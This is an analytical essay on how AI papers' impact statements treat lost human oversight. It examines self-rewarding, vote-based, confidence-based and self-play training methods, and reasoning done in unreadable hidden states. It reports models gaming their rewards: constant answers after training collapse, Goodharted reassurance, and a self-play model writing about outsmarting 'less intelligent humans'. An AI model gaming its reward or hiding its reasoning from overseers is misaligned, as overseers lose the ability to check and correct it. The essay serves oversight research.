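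Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, both professionals and ordinary users, about their concerns over language technology. In response to an open question, asked before they saw any list of harms, many wrote that they feared losing control and supervision of the models. One asked whether we might be unable to shut language models down in the future. The impact statements rarely raised such concerns. When the researchers sorted all the concerns into an existing list of risks, 55 of them, including the autonomy of AI and a lack of supervision, did not fit any category. About four-fifths of those 55 came only from the survey.

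A fear of losing supervision scores 2 on the scale, higher than most authors' statements would. But survey respondents could write about any danger from AI as a whole, while authors were writing about a single paper. A researcher might worry about losing control of AI and still think a new translation dataset has nothing to do with it. The survey sample also came from online networks, and most respondents were between 20 and 40.

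*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines statements that were optional rather than compulsory. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offers authors an extra page for ethics. In 2024, authors used it in 37 of 133 papers, or 28%. In six of the 37, they wrote only that an ethics board had approved their study, and in two more they discussed no harm in detail. In the other 29, the most common subjects were copyright infringement, with 13 mentions, and the loss of artists' jobs, with eight.

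NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, 49 had one. In their guidelines, the organizers ask about funding, conflicts of interest and informed consent, and many authors wrote a single paragraph on just those subjects. Requiring a statement evidently gets authors to write one, and they largely write about what the organizers ask. This is some reason to think authors would discuss oversight if a conference asked about it, though many might write only a stock sentence.

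Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had an author from industry. They found a statement in 13. Authors mentioned copyright in only two, and Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging the problem. This is plausible, but the numbers are small. These authors also mentioned harm to artists' livelihoods more often than those at ISMIR, in seven of 13 statements compared with eight of 29, although companies would presumably be wary of that subject too.

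Many NeurIPS authors now give their views on impact in a line or two of the checklist. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "not applicable" to the question about positive and negative impacts. It explains that it discusses benefits, such as a more efficient way to diagnose training problems, but no harms, because the method is "itself a tool for furthering understanding of neural networks". This explanation is fair with regard to oversight, since better understanding usually helps people supervise a model. But a paper that discusses benefits does have an impact, so the correct answer was "no".

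### What the counts cannot show

A word count does not show whether an author is promising that a method is safe or warning that it isn't. The word "human" occurs 415 times in the 2020 statements, and it could refer to human oversight or to photographs of human faces.

Reading by hand solves this problem, but counting themes shows only what authors thought of and very little about how well they thought it through. A vague remark that a method may raise privacy issues counts the same as a page on how an attacker could recover a patient's records. Nanayakkara and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also built their categories from the statements they read. If a handful of authors had written about human oversight, the researchers might have filed their remarks under another heading, such as reliability. The absence of human oversight from the main themes is good evidence that authors rarely discussed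 it, but not that they never did.

These counts don't measure whether the forecasts came true, and no published study appears to have compared conference impact statements with the harms that followed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closest, comparing the risks developers reported for their models with 967 risks listed by researchers in the MIT Risk Repository and 869 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by January 2025. A similar comparison is possible for the 2020 statements that Ashurst and colleagues collected and released as an open dataset. It would work better for some harms than others because the incident database relies on media reports of AI systems that failed or caused harm. Journalists are unlikely to report that a training method no longer includes a check if nothing has yet gone wrong.

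### The GPT-3 statement with hindsight

Foresight was more likely in the GPT-3 paper than in most, because its impact statement was by far the longest of 2020 and some of its authors mainly analyzed ethical questions. The paper also won one of the conference's best paper awards.

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually trained earlier models further on labeled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a typed instruction or a few examples, without further training. The table compares what OpenAI's researchers wrote in the statement with what had happened by 2026.

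| Subject | What the researchers wrote in 2020 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive writing | Better models could make misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays cheaper to produce | People used language models for all of these |
| Skilled attackers | Analysts saw no clear change in the operations of state-backed groups, but more controllable models would attract malicious users | AI companies had reported state-linked groups using their models |
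| Bias | The model associated 83% of 388 tested occupations more with men, and also reproduced racial and religious stereotypes | Developers had reduced crude stereotypes, but bias remained a common problem |
| Energy | Training took a great deal of computation, but a trained model could write 100 pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and efficiency might improve | Models had become more efficient, but total electricity use rose as far more people used them |
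| Jobs | No discussion of unemployment | Unemployment had become a common public worry about AI |
| Human oversight | No discussion of people losing the ability to supervise models | Researchers were training models on tasks and guidance that the models wrote themselves |

The forecast about misuse holds up best. The researchers named particular abuses and explained that the model's output was still too unreliable and hard to control for them. They expected other researchers to solve these problems eventually, and developers did so within a few years, largely by training models on people's ratings of their answers. The discussion of energy was accurate for a single page of text but gave little idea of how total use would grow. The researchers also did not foresee that people might become dependent on chatbots, a concern that Karamolegkou and colleagues later heard from the public.

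The paper scores 1 on the scale from 0 to 4. It would score much higher on a scale for misuse, but it does not present weaker human oversight as a harm. It comes close when it discusses a bot that spreads disinformation. According to the paper, even if 99% of the bot's posts made sense, a person would still have to filter out the rest, which limits how large the operation can become. The same reasoning applies to honest businesses. As a model becomes more reliable, a company has less reason to pay someone to read its output, and the remaining errors get through. The paper would have scored 3 if it had extended the argument to this case.

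Two other passages are relevant to supervision but do not justify a higher grade. Among the model's limitations, the researchers noted that its decisions were hard to interpret, but they presented this as a common feature of deep learning and did not connect it with supervision. They also carefully investigated whether questions from standard tests had leaked into the training data, which could inflate the model's scores. This concerns people's ability to judge a model, but the researchers were checking the accuracy of their own results and did not discuss how people would judge the model once it was in use.

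That would have been a natural subject for this paper. Developers who collect labeled examples for a task can set some aside to measure how often a model gets it wrong, but users who type in two or three examples have no such measurement. An invented sentence at grade 3 might read: "Because the model attempts new tasks from a few examples, people may rely on it for tasks where nobody has measured its errors."

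None of the four reviewers on NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) raised this either, though all of them praised the paper's discussion of impacts. One thought the discussion could have made "a great NeurIPS paper in itself", and another wanted more of it in the main text. The first reviewer also listed among the paper's strengths its progress toward a system that could perform many tasks "with little to no supervision", which in context meant with fewer labeled examples.

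## How can a training method do without outside supervision, and what check is lost?

GPT-3's users no longer had to collect labeled examples for each new task. Newer methods also remove labels from training. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and the reward usually comes from external supervision, such as an answer key. Since 2024, researchers have developed several methods in which the model supplies some or all of the reward itself. Other researchers have built models that learn from ordinary text but do much of their reasoning in a form people cannot read.

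### A model that grades its own answers

Chatbot developers usually have people compare pairs of responses, then train the chatbot to write the kind that people prefer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model make the comparisons. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses, and on 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. Then they ran two rounds of the following steps:

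1. A separate model writes new instructions in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each instruction.
3. The same model scores each response out of five, using criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The researchers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and train the model to favor the first.

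In this method, people no longer compare the new responses, but they still supply the starting examples and scoring criteria. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training in each round.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, in 9.94% of comparisons before the first round and 20.44% after the second. The responses also more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain because judges tend to rate long answers highly. But the researchers also preferred the later versions when they compared responses to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote which.

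The model's judgment did not get worse over this short run. On pairs of responses that people had ranked, its ranking matched theirs 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second. It still ranked almost a fifth of the pairs the opposite way, and nobody corrected such mistakes during training.

### Reward for agreement or confidence

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key for math problems with a vote. The title is short for "test-time reinforcement learning", in which the model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Training then rewards the responses that gave that answer. People still write the questions and the program that extracts the answers.

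The method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American high school math competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. On a larger set of math problems, the model improved almost as much as when the researchers trained it on the real answers. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The method helped less with harder problems. A smaller model improved from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level of the larger math set, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. This is a drawback for a method meant to replace human labels, because people have the most trouble labeling hard problems.

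*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) trains a language model by rewarding it for its own confidence. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The more confident it is, the more it concentrates the probability on a few tokens rather than spreading it evenly. The paper measures this with "self-certainty", the average of KL(U ‖ p) over all the tokens in a response, where p is the model's set of probabilities, U is an even spread, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The model writes seven responses to each question, and training favors the ones with above-average self-certainty.

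This method also removes the answer key and keeps the human-written questions. It raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on a math test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with the answer key. On programming problems, which neither version had trained on, the confidence reward raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the version trained with the answer key scored 8.5%.

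### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written questions too. One model both sets the tasks and solves them. It writes a short Python program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program and records the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks the answer by running code. To start the process, the researchers supplied one program, which returned its input unchanged.

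The model also gets a reward for setting useful tasks. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task. Otherwise it is one minus the success rate, so the reward is 0.75 for a task that the model solves a quarter of the time. This favors tasks that are difficult but possible.

A coding model with seven billion parameters averaged 40.2% on math and programming tests before this training and 50.4% afterwards. The latter score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people chose.

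The "zero" in the title means that the method uses no human-chosen training problems. The code runner still provides external supervision, like the checking program in the playbook method. If the model predicts the wrong output, it earns no reward for accuracy, however confident it is. But people no longer decide what the model practices, beyond a few filters such as a ban on programs that use certain sensitive packages.

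### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many recent models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, so people can read the steps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can do more of this work internally. The model turns each token of its input into a list of 5,280 numbers, called a hidden state. A block of four layers then updates the hidden states repeatedly, each time using the encoded input and the hidden states from the previous step. After the last repetition, a few final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

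On grade-school math problems, the model scored 0% with one repetition and 34.8% with 32. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of repetition, because the researchers had trained the model to use many repetitions. They also trained a version without the loop, which scored 1.8% after 180 billion tokens of text, compared with 9.0% for the looped version after the same amount.

This design trains the model to predict ordinary text, as most language models do, and checks each prediction against that text, so it removes no external supervision. It partly reduces human oversight, because nobody can read 32 successive lists of numbers as an argument, though the model can still write out some of its steps.

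Researchers can also recover some information from the hidden states. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models and found that in three, the hidden states settled into a stable, repeating cycle. They also trained simple decoders to read the answer to a multiple-choice question from the hidden states. But a decoder can only be used for the question it was trained on, while someone reading a page of text may notice a problem nobody had thought to look for.

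### A vote that rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the wrong one 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The model answers 11 times, and training rewards every attempt that gave the majority answer. Under the binomial distribution, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, and training then rewards only the wrong attempts. A person who knew the answer would reward only the right attempts, and there would almost always be at least one, since all 11 are wrong only 0.4% of the time.

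Each reward makes the winning answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote. The table shows how this could develop. It assumes that after each round, the model's chance of giving an answer becomes the chance that answer had of winning the previous vote. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but on average in the same direction. The average reward is the share of the 11 attempts that match the winner.

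| Rounds of training | Right answers if the model starts out 60% wrong | Right answers if the model starts out 60% right | Average reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3% | 97% | 0.97 |
| 3 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 1.00 |

Without any labels, a model that starts out right 60% of the time soon answers correctly almost every time, but one that starts out wrong 60% of the time becomes just as consistent in its mistake. The rewards are identical, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell which model had learned the wrong answer.

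More generally, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is true, according to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025). *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a two-answer vote into two kinds. The vote can miss the model's most likely answer by chance, or that answer can itself be wrong. With m attempts, and a most likely answer whose probability is d above one half, the chance of the first kind of error is at most exp(−2md²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. More attempts do not help with the second kind.

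In the example, more attempts make the result worse. The model favors the wrong answer, so the right answer wins the vote only by chance, and with 101 attempts instead of 11, the wrong answer wins about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues also conclude that without external supervision, developers generally cannot tell which questions the model tends to get wrong, because a large majority looks reliable whether its answer is right or wrong.

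A wrong vote does less damage when a question has many possible answers. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of the AIME training, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the voted answer and rightly earned nothing. With only two possible answers, a wrong vote rewards every wrong answer. Having more possible answers reduces how many wrong answers are rewarded, but a wrong vote still never rewards a right one.

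### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a math model on about 17,400 competition problems, rewarding it only for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training used the real answers, and peaked at roughly double the starting level. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall, and it then collapsed just as the reward suddenly jumped. By then the model was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward, because that answer is always the majority.

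Other researchers have found similar failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that had trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and got the full reward both times. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three methods that rely on the model's own signals all collapsed on two sets of math problems, and two of them reached the highest rewards fastest.

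The evidence on confidence rewards is less consistent. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score confidence, accuracy collapsed around the hundredth training step. They saw no collapse when the model being trained scored its own confidence, with the scores changing as it learned.

That stability may not last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several methods that reward agreement or confidence and found that performance always rose and then fell. The timing depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices. They argue that all these methods mainly make a model more confident in the answers it already tends to give, which helps if its more confident answers tend to be correct. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's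 most common answers were all wrong at first, so wrong votes on a few questions evidently need not ruin a model's other abilities.

A total collapse is easy to spot. Anyone reading the sucrose answer would see that 68.4 grams had become 0, even without an answer key. If a model with unreadable reasoning made the same mistake, a reader would see only the 0. A plausible wrong answer that gradually becomes more common, as in the two-answer example, is more worrying for oversight. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows each round. Its remedy is to check answers with an outside tool, which restores some of the external supervision that the vote had replaced.

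### Changes in safety behavior

Training on majority votes can also strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse or comply with harmful requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that mostly refused such requests refused more often after this training, while models that mostly complied became more harmful. The effect on refusals was stronger, probably because refusals resemble each other and easily form a majority, while harmful responses vary more.

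This is only partly reassuring for developers whose models already behave well. A model may refuse most kinds of harmful request but usually comply with one kind. Training on votes could strengthen both tendencies, and an average across all kinds might show an improvement even though the model complied more often with that one.

*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, reports a different sign of trouble. While solving a task, a version built on Llama 3.1, another Meta model, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The phrase may have been close to nonsense, and a few odd passages do not show that the training made the model dangerous. But the code runner checks only the final answer, so such a passage does not affect whether the answer counts as correct. The researchers found it because the model reasoned in text and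 someone read it.

### What the outside check was for

A label helps because it does not depend on the model's answers. In the two-answer example, the 11 attempts all come from the same model and share its bias, so they are not independent evidence. Someone who works out the answer separately may also be wrong, but usually for different reasons. Training that rewards agreement or confidence loses this independent comparison. If developers also stop measuring accuracy, nothing corrects the error and nobody learns of it.

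When a model grades its own answers, no person judges which response is better. That judgment matters most where no answer key exists, such as in deciding whether advice is honest or merely sounds helpful. *Absolute Zero* loses less because it keeps an independent test of correctness. Its users can still catch a wrong output, but nobody has reviewed whether the model should be practicing those tasks. A looped model can have all the usual labels and tests, but people lose a way to find out how it reached an answer that passed.

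### Could less labeling improve oversight?

A training method that needs less human labeling could plausibly free some of people's time for harder checks, such as investigating strange answers, testing a model in unfamiliar situations or reading its reasoning closely. Labeling is slow and repetitive. Yuan and colleagues started with fewer than 5,000 examples and point out that some competing models relied on more than a million human annotations, which would take almost 17,000 hours at one minute each. An expert who examines 100 difficult cases may learn more about a model than many hurried raters who each compare thousands of easy ones.

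Human labels also have drawbacks. Zhao, Kang and colleagues say that human annotation is expensive and may be biased, and Shafayat and colleagues note that people may not know the correct answers to the problems that future models work on. Yuan and colleagues argue that human ability limits what a model can learn from human preferences. They suggest that a model whose judgment improves with each round of training might also catch safety problems that earlier versions missed, though they did not test this.

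But imperfect labels can still be useful. In the two-answer example, training moves toward the truth if the person labeling the question is right more than half the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Her advantage over the vote, which is right only a quarter of the time, disappears if she tends to make the same mistake as the model. This is quite possible, since models learn from human writing and pick up common misconceptions. For questions like these, a calculation or an experiment would be a better check than another opinion.

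The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when accuracy had peaked, so developers could stop training before the collapse. The model can train without labels while people use a few to measure its accuracy. Developers can test safety in the same way, which would be a good use of the time they save on labeling. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave *Absolute Zero* models standard safety tests before and after self-training.

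These methods don't require developers to do any of this, though. Training runs just as well if they spend the savings on a larger model. Small labeled sets also work best for problems that people can already solve, while much of the interest in these methods comes from the prospect of training on problems that people cannot solve. Some answers are much easier to check than to find, and for those, outside checks can continue. He and colleagues found early signs that rewards based on such checks keep improving a model without the collapse they saw elsewhere. For questions whose answers are hard even to check, people would have neither labels for training nor a reliable way to measure whether the model was improving.

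## Do papers on such methods mention oversight, and could their authors have foreseen the risk?

Researchers who develop a method that needs less human supervision usually know it does, because that was often their aim. They may not consider what people will stop noticing as a result. Ten papers from 2022 to 2026 show how much authors differ on this.

### Ten papers and their grades

The ten include *Absolute Zero*, the self-rewarding method, the study of looped models, and the 2025 papers on self-challenging agents and intrinsic exploration. The oldest, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used a language model instead of people to judge which answers were harmful. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) builds on the self-rewarding method. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes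 AI agents that redesign one of Meta's search ranking models largely on their own. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) and *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) try to make reinforcement learning more efficient.

This convenience sample combines well-known papers on reducing supervision with recent papers that include an impact statement or a completed NeurIPS checklist. Three of the ten papers use methods that keep their outside reward, and these serve as a comparison. The sample can show the range of what authors write, but it is too small and selective to show how common any answer is. The grades follow the scale from 0 to 4, and a second reader might change some of them by a point.

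| Paper | What people no longer do | Where the passage is | What the authors wrote | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | Label harmful answers | Broader impacts section | Less need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not observed | 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Compare new answers | Limitations section | Reward hacking and safety tests are matters for later work | 1 |
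| *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025 | Compare new answers | Impact statement | ICML's ready-made text | 0 |
| *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, 2025 | Set practice tasks | Impact statement | Less human supervision is a benefit, but human values must survive self-improvement | 1 |
| *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Choose training problems | Introduction and discussion | The method still needs oversight | 2 |
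| Blayney and colleagues, 2026 | Read the model's reasoning as text | NeurIPS checklist and appendix | Their own work does little harm, but their field may lose control of how models reason | 3 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Approve each change to a model | NeurIPS checklist and broader impact section | Several risks listed but not discussed, and a call for human accountability | 1 |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, 2025 | No change | NeurIPS checklist | "Not applicable" | 0 |
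| Osband, 2026 | No change | NeurIPS checklist | "Not applicable", as foundational research | 0 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | No change | NeurIPS checklist and appendix | "Yes", followed only by benefits | 0 |

None of the papers scores 4. The zero for the 2025 self-rewarding paper is a criticism of how its authors treated oversight, because its method continues a line of work in which no person compares the model's new answers, yet they used the same text that an author with nothing to report would use. The three comparison papers also score zero, but their methods keep an outside reward and so may have no oversight risk worth reporting.

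### Two papers that explain how oversight weakens

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful answers. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers. They then gave a model pairs of answers, each with one of 16 principles they had written, and asked which answer was less harmful. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the researchers trained a reward model on both sets.

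In a two-paragraph section headed "Broader Impacts", they wrote that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to train and deploy systems that have "not been thoroughly tested and observed by humans", and that developers might then release models with "unforeseen failure modes". This scores 3 because it explains how the method could weaken oversight. People who label answers also see them, so a developer who no longer needs the labels can release a model whose answers hardly anyone has seen.

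Their experiments contain a small example of such a failure. When the researchers trained a model for too long, it began adding stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers attribute this to Goodharting, in which training optimizes a measure so heavily that it no longer reflects what people wanted. The reward model evidently scored these replies highly, but a person who read a few dozen of them would have noticed the pattern.

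The paper also contains most of what a 4 requires. The researchers say they still want people to supervise training, but with less effort, in a form that is easier to inspect, and where it is most useful. They had the model write out its reasons for preferring one answer, and they had paid workers compare the finished models. But they offered none of this as a response to the danger they had described. Instead, they followed the warning with the benefit that companies may no longer need an "army" of people to do the unpleasant work of provoking harmful answers. Those people would also have observed the system.

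In an appendix, Blayney and colleagues call the potential harm of their own work minor because they study existing looped models and introduce no new ones. They then warn about their field as a whole. If models reason in hidden states rather than in text, they write, "we lose controllability and interpretability", and researchers must find ways to keep that control before anyone deploys such systems at scale. This also scores 3, because they identify the loss of readable text and explain its consequences. Their call for more research is too general to count as a mitigation.

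The researchers may understate their own contribution, since they also offer practical guidance for designing looped models. In one experiment, they trained versions of a small model that differed mainly in one number, which sets how strongly each repetition carries over the result of the last. They used at most 16 repetitions in training. When they ran the models for more repetitions than that, the version with the number set to 1.0 got worse at predicting text, while the version set to 0.25 remained stable. A developer could use this result to build a model that does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it, so the paper itself, and not only the field, has a modest effect.

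In 2021, many NeurIPS authors attributed harms to their subfield, usually to explain why they had little to add. Blayney and colleagues also attribute the harm to their subfield, but they describe it in full, so a reader who wants to use looped models learns what to worry about. Bai and colleagues go further by attributing the risk to "our constitutional methods".

### Warnings outside the impact statement

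The clearest warning in *Absolute Zero* comes in the closing discussion. Zhao and colleagues admit that they did not address how to manage a system of self-improving parts safely. They conclude that their method reduces the need for people to choose tasks but "still necessitates oversight due to lingering safety concerns". They also call for future work on training with safety in mind, in a bullet point in the introduction headed "Safety alarms ringing".

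The paper names the risk but does not say what people might have caught if they had chosen the tasks, so the passage scores 2. An invented sentence at grade 3 might read: "Because the model picks its own problems, it could practice a skill that nobody intended it to have, and its mathematics scores would not reveal this."

They were also warning about something that had already happened. They write that the passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" surprised them, and they base their conclusion about oversight on such passages. Without the version built on Llama 3.1, they might not have given a warning, even though people would have had the same role in choosing tasks. The rest of the paper presents a smaller human role as an advantage. In the abstract, they raise the concern that reliance on human supervision may not scale, and in a caption they promise continuous self-improvement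 "entirely without human intervention". Someone who reads only the first pages learns much more about the benefit than about the risk.

Yuan and colleagues put their cautions in a limitations section. They call their results preliminary because they had tried only a few rounds of training in one setting, and they leave safety evaluations to later work. They also want to know whether their method allows reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. One language model supplied the training reward and another, GPT-4, judged some of the final tests, which they say may need deeper analysis even though the models are different.

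That last remark comes close to describing an oversight risk. If both models share a blind spot, the first will reward a flaw and the second will miss it. But Yuan and colleagues raise this as a doubt about their results, not as a way people could lose track of what a model has learned, so the paper scores 1. They already had the evidence for a stronger statement, and an invented grade 3 version might read: "The model scores its own answers, so training rewards any flaw that its scoring overlooks. Even after two rounds, it disagreed with people on 18% of the pairs we tested."

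*MLE Agents* describes automated engineering rather than a new way to reward a language model, but its method also removes a human check. The agents propose a change to the ranking model, write the code, run the training and keep the change if a test score improves enough. In 31 days they completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes, more than ten a day. Engineers set the goal, occasionally redirected the search and reviewed the final model, but the agents did not wait for approval at each step.

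Li and colleagues describe several problems that people had to catch. An early version of the system pursued a measure of clicks that gave too much credit for easily predicted results, and improvements on this measure did not reliably help users. Engineers diagnosed the fault and replaced the measure. The agents also tried eight unsuccessful changes in a row to the training optimizer before a person steered them elsewhere. In a test on real users, the final model increased searches by 0.23% but made the page slower to appear. Li and colleagues comment that an agent pursuing quality alone will not bring up such a trade-off.

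Human oversight worked in each of these cases, and together they show why it was needed. The authors report them as engineering lessons. In the broader impact section, they call for independent tests of what agents claim, lasting logs of every decision and "explicit human accountability". These are sensible remedies for weak oversight, but the authors never describe it as a harm. A generous reader could give the paper a 2. The stricter grade is consistent with the one for *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, which also mentions supervision without presenting its loss as a danger.

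Where a warning appears in a paper affects who sees it. A keyword search like the one by Liu and colleagues would probably miss the closing discussion of *Absolute Zero*, and an ethics reviewer who turned straight to an impact statement could miss it too. But a researcher who wants to build on a method probably reads its limitations more carefully than its impact statement, so a warning among the limitations may reach the people who most need it.

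### What the checklist answers reveal

Five of the ten papers include a NeurIPS checklist, but the answers to its question about positive and negative impacts don't reliably indicate what the authors wrote. The two papers with a "yes" answer are the looped-model paper, which scores 3, and *TGRL*, which scores 0.

In *TGRL*, Lin and colleagues have a model answer each question many times, with some attempts more predictable and others more varied. They then measure whether the varied attempts earned more reward from an outside checker. Their only justification for answering "yes" is that the paper "discusses societal impacts of the proposed method". That discussion, in an appendix, covers cheaper research, tutoring, software testing and scientific computing. They also say they don't claim to have solved safety-critical decision making or tasks where feedback is hard to verify. This is a useful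 limit on the method's scope, but it is not a negative impact, and the question asks for both positive and negative impacts.

Osband answered "not applicable" and explained that there was "no direct path to negative applications" beyond those of any improvement in training efficiency. He also wrote that using less computation would help the environment, which is itself an impact. His explanation is reasonable as far as oversight is concerned, because his method decides which of a model's attempts should go through the part of training that uses the most computation, and the reward for each attempt still comes from outside.

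The "no" from Li and colleagues is the most candid of the five. They admit that they discuss benefits but have not yet given a comparably concrete account of risks "such as reward misspecification, adaptive overfitting, unsafe model changes", higher computing use and unequal effects on users. Reward misspecification means rewarding the wrong thing, which had happened with their measure of clicks. They knew of the risk and had an example of it, so they could have written that account. A reader learns more from this "no" than from the "yes" in *TGRL*, but still has to connect the risk with the example.

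### The case that authors could not have known

Osband's answer reflects the view behind ICML's scope clause and NeurIPS's advice on generic algorithms, that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general method. When Yuan and colleagues posted their paper in January 2024, they could not know which companies would adopt self-rewarding training, what tasks they would use it for, or whether they would keep other checks. Fewer labels weaken oversight only if developers do not replace the labelers' work.

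Authors may also have good reasons to expect the opposite effect. Bai and colleagues argue that feedback in ordinary language is easier to inspect and improve than a large dataset of individual human preferences. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read, unlike a set of 182,831 comparisons. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a model becomes more capable than its teachers, checking its answers by running code may be more reliable than relying on those teachers. They also expect code to be harder to cheat than a reward model trained on what people like. Authors who leave out a risk because they think they have replaced a poor check with a better one are not hiding it.

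Hindsight also makes it hard to judge fairly what authors could have foreseen. Someone checking a 2024 paper for a warning about oversight already knows what the warning should say, but the authors had to choose it from a long list of possible harms, most of which will never happen. It is therefore fair to judge them only on what they could have worked out from their method and results at the time.

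### The case that they could

Even on that test, uncertainty does not show that the risk was unforeseeable, because some authors did describe it. Bai and colleagues published their warning in December 2022, 13 months before the self-rewarding paper. They reasoned that because their method needed less human feedback, it would let developers release a system with less human observation. They wrote that this "could" lead to unforeseen failures, which is about as much confidence as the evidence allowed, and they made no predictions about particular applications or companies.

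Authors usually know the premise of such a warning, and in most of these papers it is a selling point. Yuan and colleagues end by anticipating improvement beyond the human preferences that developers typically use for training, and *Absolute Zero* advertises the lack of human data in its title. Once authors have written that people no longer need to do a certain job, they only have to ask what else those people were doing. If they conclude that it was nothing important, a sentence explaining why would be useful to readers.

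Bai and colleagues were not typical authors. They worked at a company that says a great deal about AI safety, and they thank Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on the supervision of AI, for discussions. Their example shows that specialists could foresee the risk in 2022, but not that an ordinary machine learning researcher could. The other two papers that scored at least 2 provide some evidence about ordinary researchers, since neither is mainly about safety. Blayney and colleagues mostly work at the University of Oxford and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. *Absolute Zero* comes from Tsinghua University, Pennsylvania State University and an institute in Beijing. But these papers were written in 2025 and 2026, when the subject was much better known.

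Machine learning researchers are also good at working out how their methods fail, and Osband's paper includes a careful example. His method ranks a model's attempts by "delight", which is the advantage (how much better the reward was than expected) multiplied by the surprisal (−log of the probability that the model gave to that action), and trains only on the top-ranked attempts. In his example, one slot machine always pays $1, and another pays $50 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing, which averages 50 cents a try.

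If the model plays the worse machine 1% of the time, a jackpot has an advantage of about 49 and a surprisal of about 4.6, which gives a delight of about 226. An ordinary dollar from the better machine has a delight close to zero. The method therefore keeps the jackpot, and training pushes the model toward the worse machine. Osband shows that nothing calculated from the reward and the model's probabilities for a single attempt can distinguish a real discovery from luck. In an experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, he confirms that performance collapses when the reward for one action is noisy enough.

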